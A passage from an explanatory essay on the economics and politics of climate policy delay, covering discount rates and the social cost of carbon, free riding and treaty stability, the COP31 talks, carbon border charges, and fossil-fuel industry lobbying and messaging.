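This survey asked about benefits that are certain, whereas Nordhaus's rate includes a premium for risk, so the two rates were closer than they look. In Barrage and Nordhaus's (2024) version of DICE, the riskless rate is 2 per cent, the same as the experts' median. They add 2.5 percentage points because they assume money spent on cutting emissions, like money in shares, pays off best when the economy does well. If Weitzman's insurance argument is right, it pays off best when things go badly, and the premium should be subtracted. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the evidence for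 their assumption is thin.

### The rate in American policy

The discount rate entered American policy through the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Federal agencies used this estimate to decide whether rules such as fuel-economy standards were worth their cost. A rule that costs $1 billion and avoids 20 million tonnes of emissions just passes at $51 a tonne, with benefits of $1.02 billion. At $190 a tonne the benefits are $3.8 billion, and at $5 they are $100 million.

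All three figures are close to ones the government has used. The Obama administration adopted a common method in 2010, with a central rate of 3 per cent. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States and applied rates of 3 and 7 per cent, which gave figures between about $1 and $7. The Biden administration returned to counting global damage and to a rate of 3 per cent, which gave $51.

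*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert et al., 2022) put the damage at $185 a tonne, with a range of $44 to $413. It used a near-term discount rate of 2 per cent and updated projections of climate, population and damage. In Barrage and Nordhaus's model, lowering the rate from 3 to 2 per cent doubles the social cost of carbon, so the lower rate probably accounts for about half of the increase from $51. The Environmental Protection Agency adopted a similar central figure of $190 in December 2023.

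On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump disbanded the group that maintained the government's estimates of the cost of greenhouse gas emissions. That May, the White House told agencies to leave that cost out of their analyses unless a law plainly required it.

The official US estimate of the social cost of carbon rose and fell with the party in power, while the evidence of damage grew stronger. This suggests that administrations chose the method partly for the answer it gave, under pressure from industry and others. A president who wants fewer rules can lower the estimate by picking a high discount rate, or abolish the calculation. Even the highest estimate, $190 a tonne, did not require emitters to pay that amount, since the United States has never had a federal carbon price.

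### Actual and recommended prices

High discount rates do not seem to be the main reason for delay, because governments on average charge less for carbon than even the high-rate models recommend. According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), 87 carbon pricing policies cover just over 29 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. Climate Focus' *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2025* shows that this average refers to schemes already in force. Averaged over all emissions, including the 71 per cent that carry no carbon price, the price is about $6 a tonne.

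| Price or estimated damage | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|
| Average carbon price across all the world's emissions | 6 |
| Average where a carbon price exists | 21 |
| Damage in 2025, constant rate of 5% (Barrage and Nordhaus) | 37 |
| Damage in 2025, best policy at their usual rate (Barrage and Nordhaus) | 59 |
| Damage in 2025, constant rate of 2% (Barrage and Nordhaus) | 207 |

Barrage and Nordhaus's usual discount rate starts at 4.5 per cent and declines over time. On their optimal path, the carbon price reaches $115 in 2050. Their prices are in 2019 dollars, so the gap is wider in today's money than the table shows.

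Even a constant discount rate of 5 per cent would justify a carbon price six times the actual average of $6. In the model, doubling the discount rate cuts the estimated damage to roughly a quarter. If that pattern continued, the rate would have to be about 12 per cent to bring the damage down to $6, and none of the experts whom Drupp and colleagues surveyed recommended more than 10 per cent.

Governments mostly didn't follow even the cautious advice of economists who favoured high discount rates, which was to start gently and tighten later. In 2008 Nordhaus recommended a starting price of roughly $7 a tonne of carbon dioxide on all emissions. Two years later, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*, only 7 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions carried any carbon price. Coverage has since risen to about 30 per cent, so governments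 have been tightening, but they started from a much lower level than these economists proposed.

A better defence is that a carbon price is only one kind of climate policy. Governments also subsidise wind farms, tax petrol and regulate power stations, and the $6 figure leaves out much of that. The shortfall looks far smaller when measured by temperature. UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and Barrage and Nordhaus's best policy allows 2.6°C.

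That comparison makes governments look better than it should, though, because its two numbers come from different models. In DICE itself, current policies lead to 3.6°C. DICE also assumes that replacing the last fossil fuels will cost $515 a tonne in 2050, which Barrage and Nordhaus say is high compared with some estimates. If clean energy turns out cheaper than that, warming will be lower, but the best policy will also allow less warming. So UNEP's projection doesn't show that governments are close to the optimum, although it is a good reason not to judge their whole effort by a price of $6.

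Differences in carbon prices between regions are also hard to explain by discounting. Prices in Europe and Central Asia average $68 a tonne, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. That is a little below the price Barrage and Nordhaus recommend for 2025, adjusted for inflation since 2019. In the survey by Drupp and colleagues, economists based in Europe recommended slightly lower discount rates than those elsewhere, an average of 1.9 per cent against 2.6 per cent. In DICE, a difference of that size would less than double the price, so it can't account for the difference between $68 and the lack of any federal price in the United States.

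The dispute over discounting may explain why some advisers wanted $59 a tonne and others $207, but it does not explain $6. Barrage and Nordhaus count damage worldwide. A government that counted only the damage in its own country, and expected to suffer a tenth of the world's total, would put the cost of a tonne of emissions at about $6, even at their usual discount rate.

### Distrustful voters and short terms

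Voters may be reluctant to pay for distant benefits for reasons unrelated to how they value the future. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tested this in a 2012 study in which Americans judged a proposed reform of public pensions. Support was lower when the benefits were further away. Much of this difference came from doubt that the benefits would arrive at all, and the study found less evidence that impatience explained it.

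Someone who doubts the government in this way may still care a great deal about 2060. If they think a promised benefit has only a one-in-four chance of arriving, they will value it at a quarter of its size even with a discount rate of zero. A voter who pays a carbon tax today has good reason to doubt that the next government will keep it or that other countries will do their part. Canada scrapped its federal fuel charge in 2025, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice.

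Politicians have electoral reasons to favour the present. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with disaster spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent* reports that relief spending had grown thirteenfold since 1988 while preparation spending stayed flat.

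None of the discount rates economists debate would justify this neglect. At 5.5 per cent, spending that returns $15 per dollar is worthwhile even if the whole benefit takes fifty years to arrive. The problem for politicians is that voters can see relief payments but not the flood damage that prevention avoids.

Other evidence suggests that voters are less short-sighted than this. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study in which the public was more interested in preparation than earlier research implied, while legislators typically assumed people cared more about relief. Both findings could be right, since people may sincerely favour preparation when a survey mentions it and forget about it when they vote. But if legislators have misread their voters, as congressional staff did when they underestimated support for limits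 on carbon pollution, they are passing up spending that is safe and popular.

Politicians should find it harder to win votes by cutting emissions than by preparing for disasters. A sea wall protects the town that paid for it, and a storm may show its value within a few years. One country's emissions cuts protect people everywhere, mostly after the politicians responsible have retired. The electoral reward for climate policy is therefore probably even weaker than Healy and Malhotra's results suggest.

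Short terms of office do not fully explain the global shortfall in climate action. China's leaders face no competitive elections and plan many years ahead, yet China is the largest emitter. Democracies can also act early when people trust the arrangement. In the late 1990s, Canada raised pension contributions to pay for retirements decades later and put the money into a fund managed at arm's length from ministers. The people who paid more could at least expect that they or other Canadians would receive the pensions.

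## Free riding between countries

A government that cuts emissions can't promise its voters, as Canada's pension reformers could, that the benefits will stay in the country. A tonne of carbon dioxide avoided in Ottawa slows warming in Lagos just as much, and Canada has only about half a per cent of the world's people, so nearly all the benefit goes to foreigners. Economists call this a collective action problem because all countries gain if all cut emissions, but each does better by leaving the cuts to others. A country that benefits from the others' cuts without making its own is free riding.

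The claim that free riding explains the delay rests on five premises.

1. A cut in emissions benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing.
2. The country that makes the cut bears the cost.
3. Beyond the cheapest measures, a country's own share of the benefit is smaller than the cost.
4. Governments weigh costs and benefits for their country as a whole.
5. No authority can force a country to contribute.

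If all five premises hold, each country will cut emissions less than it would like all countries to. Better information won't help much, because a government can understand the science and still prefer that other countries make the cuts. Political scientists argue mostly about the fourth premise, since a country's coal miners and coastal residents want different policies.

### Ten countries and a treaty

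Suppose each of ten equal countries can make an emissions cut that costs it 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone pays 3.5 and gains 1, so it loses 2.5. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and pays 3.5, so it gains 6.5. But if one country doesn't cut and the other nine do, it receives 9 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, each country is 2.5 better off not cutting, so without a treaty nobody cuts.

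Members of a treaty decide together. If an emissions cut costs 3.5 and is worth 1 to each country, it is worth 4 to a group of four but only 3 to a group of three, so a group will make the cut only if it has at least four members. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

| Members | Each member gains | A member that left would gain | Each outsider gains | An outsider that joined would gain |
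|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 | – | – |

If one of four members left, the other three would stop cutting, and the one that left would gain nothing. An outsider's gain would fall from 4 to 1.5 if it joined, so it stays out. In a treaty of five, a member can leave knowing that the other four will keep cutting, and the same temptation exists at every larger size. Four is therefore the only stable size for a treaty that cuts anything. The world then gains 26 out of a possible 65, and the six outsiders get 24 of that.

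The economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) analyses treaties in this way. A self-enforcing treaty has to last without a world government, so its members' threats must be believable. When nine countries threaten to stop cutting emissions if the tenth leaves, the tenth has little reason to believe them, because each of the nine would give up a gain of 5.5 to punish it.

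Barrett concluded that a treaty can keep many members only when they have little to gain by cooperating. In the example, if a cut costs 7.5, the stable treaty grows to eight members, but even full cooperation would gain the world only 25. If a cut costs 1.5, full cooperation would gain 85, but the stable treaty shrinks to two members and gains 17.

The Paris Agreement seems largely consistent with Barrett's analysis, since nearly every country belongs to it and each sets its own target. Real countries are very unequal, though. China alone emits nearly a third of the world's carbon dioxide and would suffer a good part of the resulting damage. Governments also trade with each other and meet every year, which gives them ways to reward and punish one another that the simple example leaves out.

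### When everyone could lose at once

Each cut in the example brings the same small benefit. If warming instead became catastrophic at some threshold, one country's cuts might determine whether the world crossed it, and the temptation to free ride could disappear.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues studied free riding in a 2008 experiment with thirty groups of six students. Each student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. Each group had to collect €120, an average of €20 per student. If it fell short, its members risked losing all the money they had kept, and the researchers told them the odds in advance.

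| Chance of loss if the group fails | Expected money left if nobody pays | Money left if everyone pays a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Refusing to pay made sense when the risk was 10 per cent. At 90 per cent, the students stood to keep five times as much by meeting the target, yet half the groups failed, mostly by a small margin. The students knew exactly how much they had to collect and what would probably happen if they fell short.

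Governments don't know where the threshold is. In 2012, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg examined the effect of that uncertainty in a game played by groups of ten. Players could propose a target and make pledges before they contributed. Each player had €20 in a fund and twenty chips to contribute or keep, ten worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

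When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. A player whose group was on course for exactly 150 could save €1 by holding one chip back, but would then lose €15. In another version, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, and players learned it only after contributing. Each chip in that range lowered the chance of disaster by about one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the player who gave it. The chip also paid back 5 cents, so the player spent €1 to gain 20 cents, although the group as a whole gained €2. Cooperation collapsed in this version, with groups typically contributing fewer chips than they had pledged and too few to reach even the lowest possible threshold. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have a comparable effect on cooperation.

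This might explain why governments agree on a 2°C limit but then act as if crossing it would have no particular consequence. Scientists can't say at what temperature a given ice sheet will collapse, and knowing exactly where the danger begins helps cooperation much more than knowing that climate change is dangerous. But the students were playing for small sums, and each decided only for themselves, while a government decides for both people who would gain from a climate policy and people who would lose their jobs.

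### Do governments wait for each other?

The main challenge to the free-riding explanation rests on that difference. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) reviewed policy data, archives and interviews with officials, and found the evidence for free riding weak compared with the idea's influence on research. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and with or without a treaty to deal with free riding. Aklin and Mildenberger thought conflict within countries between those who would gain from a policy and those who would lose could explain the record equally well.

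Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that these tests could not settle the matter, because standard models of collective action don't imply that governments will copy each other or that they will do nothing without a treaty. In the ten-country example, a country is 2.5 better off not cutting whether none of the others cut or all nine do, so a free rider has no reason to respond when others change their policies. But if one country were so exposed to warming that each cut was worth 4 to it, it would cut alone, even without a treaty, because its own cut would cost only 3.5.

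Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) stood by their view in their reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. Kennard and Schnakenberg seem to be right about the logic, but if free riding is compatible with governments that ignore each other, and with action before any treaty exists, then the history of climate policy does little to support it either. Aklin and Mildenberger had themselves said that free riding and domestic conflict often predict the same behaviour. A useful test needs a pattern that free riding would produce and domestic conflict would not.

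If free riding were the main reason for weak climate policy, large countries should charge more for carbon than small ones, because they suffer a larger share of the damage from their own emissions. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) compared carbon prices across countries in 2020, allowing for other influences on policy, and did not find this pattern. Sweden, with about 0.1 per cent of the world's people, taxes carbon at more than $100 a tonne, while China, with 17 per cent, has a far lower price.

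This is probably the best evidence against free riding as the main cause, but it isn't conclusive. A carbon price is only part of climate policy, and China has spent heavily on solar power and electric cars. Large countries may also have more powerful coal industries, which could hide an effect of size on carbon prices.

Voters don't seem to insist on reciprocity either. In survey experiments in China and the United States, published in 2019, Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer found that telling people that other countries had broken their promises was unlikely to undermine support for the Paris Agreement.

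### The American exits

In March 2001 George W. Bush wrote to a group of senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol because it exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and would harm the American economy. The objection to exemptions is a complaint about free riding, which the Senate had also made in 1997. But in the same letter Bush dropped a campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from American power stations, citing the price of electricity. Coal companies and utilities would have wanted that decision even if China had accepted a target.

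Other governments mostly carried on with Kyoto without the United States. The European Union and Japan ratified it in 2002, and the EU opened its carbon market in 2005. This fits Aklin and Mildenberger's argument that governments don't wait for each other, but it also fits the ten-country model, in which the five remaining members of a treaty of six still gain by cutting emissions after one leaves. When Canada withdrew in 2011, it mentioned the absence of the United States and China, but it was also far above its own target.

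The two US exits from the Paris Agreement are harder to explain as free riding. A government that wanted others to do the work could have stayed in, submitted a weak pledge and missed it without penalty, so leaving saved it very little. The US share of global climate damage can't have changed nearly enough between 2020 and 2026 to justify leaving, rejoining and leaving again, but the party in the White House changed each time.

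American estimates of the social cost of carbon also suggest that the country has not been free riding as a single unit. If it had been, we would expect presidents of both parties to have counted only damage to the United States, but only Trump's first administration did. The free-rider problem still makes it easier for people who oppose climate policy for other reasons to argue against it. "Why should we pay when China doesn't?" is an effective question because a country acting alone does pay for benefits that go mostly to others.

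### What blocked agreement at COP31

Negotiators from nearly 200 countries met in Antalya in November 2026 for COP31, the yearly conference under the 1992 climate convention. They finished almost 50 hours late without adopting the "Antalya Pact", an overall political statement proposed by the Turkish and Australian presidency. According to Hürriyet Daily News, countries did agree on 36 agenda items, including rules for carbon markets and for the fund that pays for adaptation. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) quotes and corrects newspapers that called this a COP without any agreement. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* reports that countries could not agree to extend their work programme on cutting emissions.

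At least 32 countries, including the UK and the EU, rejected the pact because the text was too weak and didn't mention fossil fuels. If that count includes each of the EU's 27 members, only a handful of other countries joined them. Veja's *Fracasso da COP31 reacende pressão por reforma das negociações climáticas da ONU* reports that China and India did not formally oppose the pact. So the governments that stopped the deal mostly wanted more action, and China, the largest emitter, was not among them.

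Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had resisted stronger language on fossil fuels, but they were not free riding in the ordinary sense. A free rider hopes that other countries will cut their emissions, whereas an oil exporter loses customers when they do, so it has a reason to oppose cuts anywhere. In the ten-country example, each cut by another country would cause an oil exporter a loss instead of the gain of 1 that the others receive, so it would prefer a treaty with no members.

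Producers had done much the same a year earlier at COP30 in Brazil. Perry World House's *Reflections from COP30* notes that more than 80 countries reportedly wanted a roadmap for leaving fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia and Russia were among the states that refused to accept the roadmap, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions*, and the final decision left it out.

Accounts conflict over who was to blame at Antalya. allAfrica describes a coalition of more than 130 countries that wanted to reaffirm a promise, made in Dubai in 2023, to move away from fossil fuels. The first draft included that language, but later drafts dropped it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. Writing for the campaign group Third World Network and relying on unnamed sources, they dispute that 130 countries supported a fossil-fuel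 roadmap, and say that groups representing more than 100 developing countries did not. Both counts could be accurate, since a country can support reaffirming the Dubai promise but oppose a roadmap for carrying it out.

Sources in the conference presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had in fact accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to passages on trade. The presidency had its own reputation to protect, so its account isn't neutral either. If it is true, the final obstacle was a dispute over trade.

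Governments divided along different lines over money. Poor countries want help adapting to floods, drought and heat. An early draft included at least $120 billion a year for this by 2035, but the presidency dropped the figure and kept only an ambition to triple the current amount, without stating what that amount was. The target would be $120 billion if the current amount is $40 billion, but $78 billion if it is $26 billion, UNEP's estimate for 2023. According to Down To Earth, the draft put adaptation needs at about $305 billion a year. The publication's *It's a shame* (2026) reports that the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, had dismissed new financial commitments before the talks began.

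The dispute over climate aid is mainly about what rich countries owe poor ones. A sea wall in Bangladesh protects Bangladeshis and doesn't lower the temperature in Germany, so Germans don't benefit when someone else pays for it. Rich countries can still free ride on each other, though, because each would rather another donor paid. The dispute also affects emissions, since some poor countries have made part of their pledged cuts conditional on foreign money.

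Free riding played little visible part at COP31. The pact would not have required any country to cut by a specific amount, so a government had nothing to gain by signing it and then shirking. Governments had already decided how much to contribute when they wrote their national pledges, months or years earlier.

### The consensus rule

The convention's members have never agreed on rules for voting on matters of substance, so they decide by consensus, which means a decision passes if nobody formally objects. Hindustan Times' *‘COP-llapse’ in Turkey* explains that a single country or a small group can therefore block a deal. In practice, whether an objection blocks a deal depends on who makes it. At Cancún in 2010 the president of the talks declared a decision adopted over Bolivia's protests, but no president is likely to overrule Saudi Arabia or the EU that way.

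Panama asked at COP31 for a way to replace consensus with a simple majority. National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making* reports that Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, told reporters that "you also need consensus to change consensus". Chatterjee and Kung add that delegates could not agree on the agenda item about how the talks make decisions and postponed it to the next summit. In December the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, announced reforms meant to make each summit build on the one before, but The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) notes that he stopped short of dropping consensus.

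Stiell defends the consensus rule because it produced the Paris Agreement, which he credits with lowering projected warming from almost 5°C to 2.6°C. That overstates the fall, since the policies in place in 2015 were already leading to just under 4°C. He has a better argument, which is that a majority could vote for a text calling for an end to oil use and Saudi Arabia could still go on selling oil. The consensus rule explains why the summits' texts are weak, but no government needs the consent of others to cut its own emissions faster.

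### Clubs, border charges and smaller agreements

If free riding is a serious obstacle, a climate agreement has to penalize countries that stay out. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would each charge at least an agreed carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of fifteen regions, no club that cut emissions much could survive without penalties, but fairly small tariffs could sustain a large one. A club with a higher carbon price needed higher tariffs.

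In the ten-country example, an outsider loses 2.5 by joining an established treaty, so a larger penalty for staying out would persuade it to join. If each member's tariffs reduce an outsider's gain by 0.5, four members can impose a loss of only 2, which is too little, while seven can impose 3.5, which is enough. Once all ten belong, full cooperation is stable because a country that left would have a net gain of 4.5, compared with 6.5 as a member. The difficulty is getting from four members to seven. The example also ignores the harm tariffs do to the countries that impose them and the chance that outsiders will retaliate.

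Trade penalties have worked in an environmental treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every country eventually joined. But only a few companies made those chemicals, and they soon had affordable substitutes. Replacing coal, oil and gas is a much larger job, and a government that could lose its steel exports might decide that accepting a tariff would cost less than replacing those fuels.

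No group of countries has set up a club like the one Nordhaus described. The G7 founded a "Climate Club" in 2022, but it imposes no tariffs on outsiders. The nearest thing in operation is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, whose charges began to apply to imports in 2026. Importers of goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser pay for the carbon dioxide emitted in making them, at about the price European producers pay, less any carbon price already paid abroad. This gives an exporting country a reason to introduce its own carbon price and keep the revenue. Turkey has been setting up a carbon market partly for that reason.

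The charge puts much less pressure on other countries than Nordhaus's proposal would, because it applies only to certain goods sold to Europe and not, for example, to electricity from a power station that supplies homes in Mumbai. Its main purpose is to stop European factories from losing business to foreign competitors that don't pay for carbon. This protection also makes a high carbon price easier to defend at home, so the charge is at least as useful against domestic opposition as against free riding abroad.

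Developing countries attacked the charge at COP31 as protectionism that punishes economies that can't afford to decarbonise. They have a point, since a poor country that has emitted little can face the same charge per tonne as a rich one that has emitted a lot. Europe could answer part of the complaint by returning the revenue to poorer exporters, but that would reopen the dispute about finance. Penalties that discourage free riding can also make consensus harder to reach.

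Other governments prefer to make agreements only with countries willing to join. The Santa Marta initiative brings together countries that want to phase out fossil fuels. Colombia and the Netherlands agreed to host its first summit in April 2026, after producers had kept the subject out of the COP30 decision. Such a group avoids the consensus rule, so no oil exporter can veto what it decides. But its members don't penalise countries for staying out, so the incentive to free ride remains.

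Countries have been quicker to join when the action pays for itself at home. The failed pact included a target to supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that around 80 countries signed up to that target separately, while allAfrica puts the number above 90. Replacing imported petrol with electricity can save a country money and make it less dependent on foreign suppliers, whatever its neighbours do. For measures like that, the third premise of the free-riding argument is false, and they are worthwhile even without a treaty.

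## Concentrated losses and organised opposition

A country that replaces petrol with electricity may save money overall, but its refineries lose customers, and they may be much better at influencing the government than the people who benefit. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Suppose a climate policy would be worth $20 a year to each of 100 million households and would cost each of ten firms $100 million a year. Suppose also that either side can shift the policy's chance of passing by 10 percentage points by spending $5 million on lobbying.

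| | Households | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 million | 10 |
| Yearly stake of each | Gains $20 | Loses $100 million |
| Yearly stake of all together | Gain $2 billion | Lose $1 billion |
| Value to each of a 10-point change in the odds | $2 | $10 million |

Any one of the firms could pay for the whole campaign and still expect to be $5 million ahead in the first year. The households could match the campaign for 5 cents each, and if they all paid, each would get $2 of expected benefit. But one household's 5 cents changes the odds by one in a billion, which is worth about two millionths of a cent to it. So most households keep their 5 cents, and the policy may fail even though the total gain is twice the total loss.

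Firms are tempted to free ride as well, but ten of them can meet, set up a trade association and notice who hasn't paid. Olson thought that large groups organise mainly when they can offer members something that outsiders don't get. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, has long offered a magazine and organised hikes, for example.

Taken literally, Olson's argument would rule out much existing environmental law. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 imposed heavy costs on car makers and power companies to give the whole public cleaner air, and it passed the Senate unanimously. Millions of Americans had joined the first Earth Day demonstrations that spring. A few firms with a lot to lose can evidently be beaten while the public is paying attention, so they have a reason to keep the public calm, or at least unsure.

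### What oil companies knew and what they advertised

Oil companies had good forecasts of global warming early. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the available projections that scientists at Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil had documented between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate, depending on the test. On average they predicted 0.2°C of warming per decade, and they were at least as good as projections from universities and governments. Supran and colleagues also note that the main US oil and gas trade association had known since at least the 1950s that its products could warm the planet, the coal industry since the 1960s, and General Motors and Ford since the 1970s.

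Supran and colleagues received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has campaigned against ExxonMobil, but anyone can check Exxon's old projections against a temperature record. It's harder to say what harm Exxon's knowledge did. Its scientists published much of their work in journals, and the Charney group had given the US government a similar forecast in 1979, so governments didn't need Exxon's unpublished work to know that warming was forecast.

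The more serious charge is that the company told the public something different. In a 2017 study, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes read 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil. About 80 per cent of the research papers and internal documents acknowledged that climate change is real and human-caused. Only 12 per cent of the companies' paid opinion pieces in the New York Times did so, while 81 per cent expressed doubt. A Mobil piece from 1997, published shortly before the Kyoto conference, argued that the science was too uncertain to justify a plan that might damage economies.

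ExxonMobil objected that the study had treated two companies as one, since Mobil had placed the earlier advertisements and Exxon had done most of the early research. Supran and Oreskes then analysed the companies separately and concluded in 2020 that each had misled the public. The Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) lists several ways ExxonMobil's public statements contradicted its own data. For example, they exaggerated uncertainty and claimed the company did not know when warming would become measurable.

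Some of the doubt was certainly spread deliberately. In 1998 a team that met at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, drafted a plan that defined victory partly as ordinary citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. It is much less clear whether such efforts changed many minds. In the 27-country experiment on scientific consensus, learning how far scientists agree hardly increased people's support for climate policy. If the effect is equally weak in the other direction, advertisements that made scientists seem divided would have done little to reduce that support. But fifteen years of advertising could have a larger effect than a single message, and the advertisements may have mattered more to politicians who wanted a respectable reason to vote no.

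### Lobbying and the Waxman-Markey bill

Companies can also lobby politicians directly. *The climate lobby* (Brulle, 2018) estimated that companies and other groups spent over $2 billion lobbying the US Congress on climate legislation between 2000 and 2016, or 3.9 per cent of all lobbying spending. Annual spending began at about $50 million and peaked at $362 million in 2009, according to Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries*. That June the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have limited most American emissions and let companies trade permits to emit.

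Industries that produce or burn fossil fuels outspent environmental groups and renewable-energy companies on climate lobbying by about ten to one. But companies have to disclose only which bills they lobby on, not which side they take. The Ecologist's *Fossil fuel industry spend ten times more on climate lobbying than greens* reports that Brulle acknowledges the biggest spenders sometimes lobbied for climate bills, so the ratio doesn't compare opponents of those bills with supporters. The ratio doesn't measure influence either, since spending peaked in the year a climate bill came closest to becoming law, presumably because companies spend most when they have the most to gain or lose.

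Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, avoided both problems by using share prices. In 2009 and 2010 people could bet online on whether the United States would adopt emissions trading, and the price of the bet showed how likely they thought it was. Suppose the odds rise from 40 to 50 per cent on a day when a power company's shares fall 0.5 per cent compared with the rest of the market. At that rate, a rise from zero to 100 per cent would cost the company about 5 per cent of its value. Meng and Rode combined many such movements to estimate what each listed firm stood to gain or lose. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, notes that they therefore didn't have to rely on firms' own statements about the bill, which may be unreliable.

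They then compared each firm's stake with its lobbying. Firms with more to gain or lose spent more, and companies spent a total of over $700 million lobbying for or against the bill, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. (Firms report total lobbying spending for each quarter, not for each bill, so estimates like this and Brulle's differ.) Meng and Rode interpreted the pattern using a model in which firms weigh the cost of lobbying against its effect on the bill's chances, and concluded that firms expecting losses lobbied more effectively than firms expecting gains.

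Lobbying on balance cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 per cent, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Meng and Rode put the expected cost to society at $60 billion. Dividing that by the 13-point drop implies the bill was worth about $460 billion.

The 13 points come from a model, not from observed changes in senators' votes. The method also leaves out privately held firms. One of these, Koch Industries, had large oil interests and was among the most determined opponents of climate legislation, so the true effect could be larger. Even so, by this estimate the bill had a 45 per cent chance of failing without any lobbying. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* mentions other reasons for the bill's defeat in the Senate, including the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which left Democrats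 without the majority they needed to overcome a filibuster, and President Obama's decision to put health care first.

Meng and Rode suggest giving free permits to carefully chosen firms, so that the most effective opponents have less reason to fight. The bill's sponsors had already tried something similar by planning to give away roughly 85 per cent of permits in the early years. The government can't sell the permits it gives away, so this approach leaves less money for the households that pay higher energy bills.

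### Weakening a law after it passes

Companies that lose a vote can try again once the public has moved on. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes studied clean-electricity laws in Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Legislators and lobbyists often can't predict what a law will do, which Stokes calls the fog of enactment. An electricity company may accept a modest target for renewable power, then discover that solar panels are reducing its sales. It goes back to the legislature or the regulator with that knowledge, while most citizens who supported the law assume the matter is settled.

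Ohio's legislature passed a renewable-energy target almost unanimously in 2008. In 2014 it froze the target for two years. In 2019 it cut the target, ended a requirement that power companies help customers save energy, and made customers subsidise two nuclear and two coal plants. FirstEnergy, an electricity company that stood to benefit, had paid about $60 million to a group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the state's House of Representatives. A jury convicted him of racketeering conspiracy in 2023.

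Most utilities can influence laws without bribing anyone, because they already have the staff and expertise to attend every hearing. Stokes's cases show how companies weaken laws, but not how often they succeed. Utilities also operated in California and New York, yet both states strengthened their targets over the same period.

### Employers, unions and owners of polluting assets

Changing the party in power doesn't always weaken opposition to climate policy. In *Carbon Captured* (2020), Matto Mildenberger compares climate politics in Australia, Norway and the United States and argues that polluting industries enjoy "double representation". Their owners and managers influence the main party of the right, while their workers' unions influence the main party of the left. A coal company and its miners' union disagree about wages, but both want the mine to stay open. The company may donate to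 conservatives while the union helps choose the Labour or Democratic candidate.

Concentrated losses help explain the US Senate's 95–0 vote against a Kyoto-style treaty in 1997. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, sponsored the resolution with a Republican. They objected to a treaty that exempted developing countries, and the main American union federation also objected to this. In 2010 Joe Manchin, another West Virginia Democrat, won a Senate seat after running a television advertisement in which he fired a rifle at a copy of the emissions-trading bill.

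A climate policy can still pass despite double representation. Norway began taxing carbon in 1991, earlier than almost any other country, but exempted much of its heavy industry or taxed it at lower rates. Mildenberger argues that when polluters help design climate policy, governments may act sooner but shift more of the cost onto consumers.

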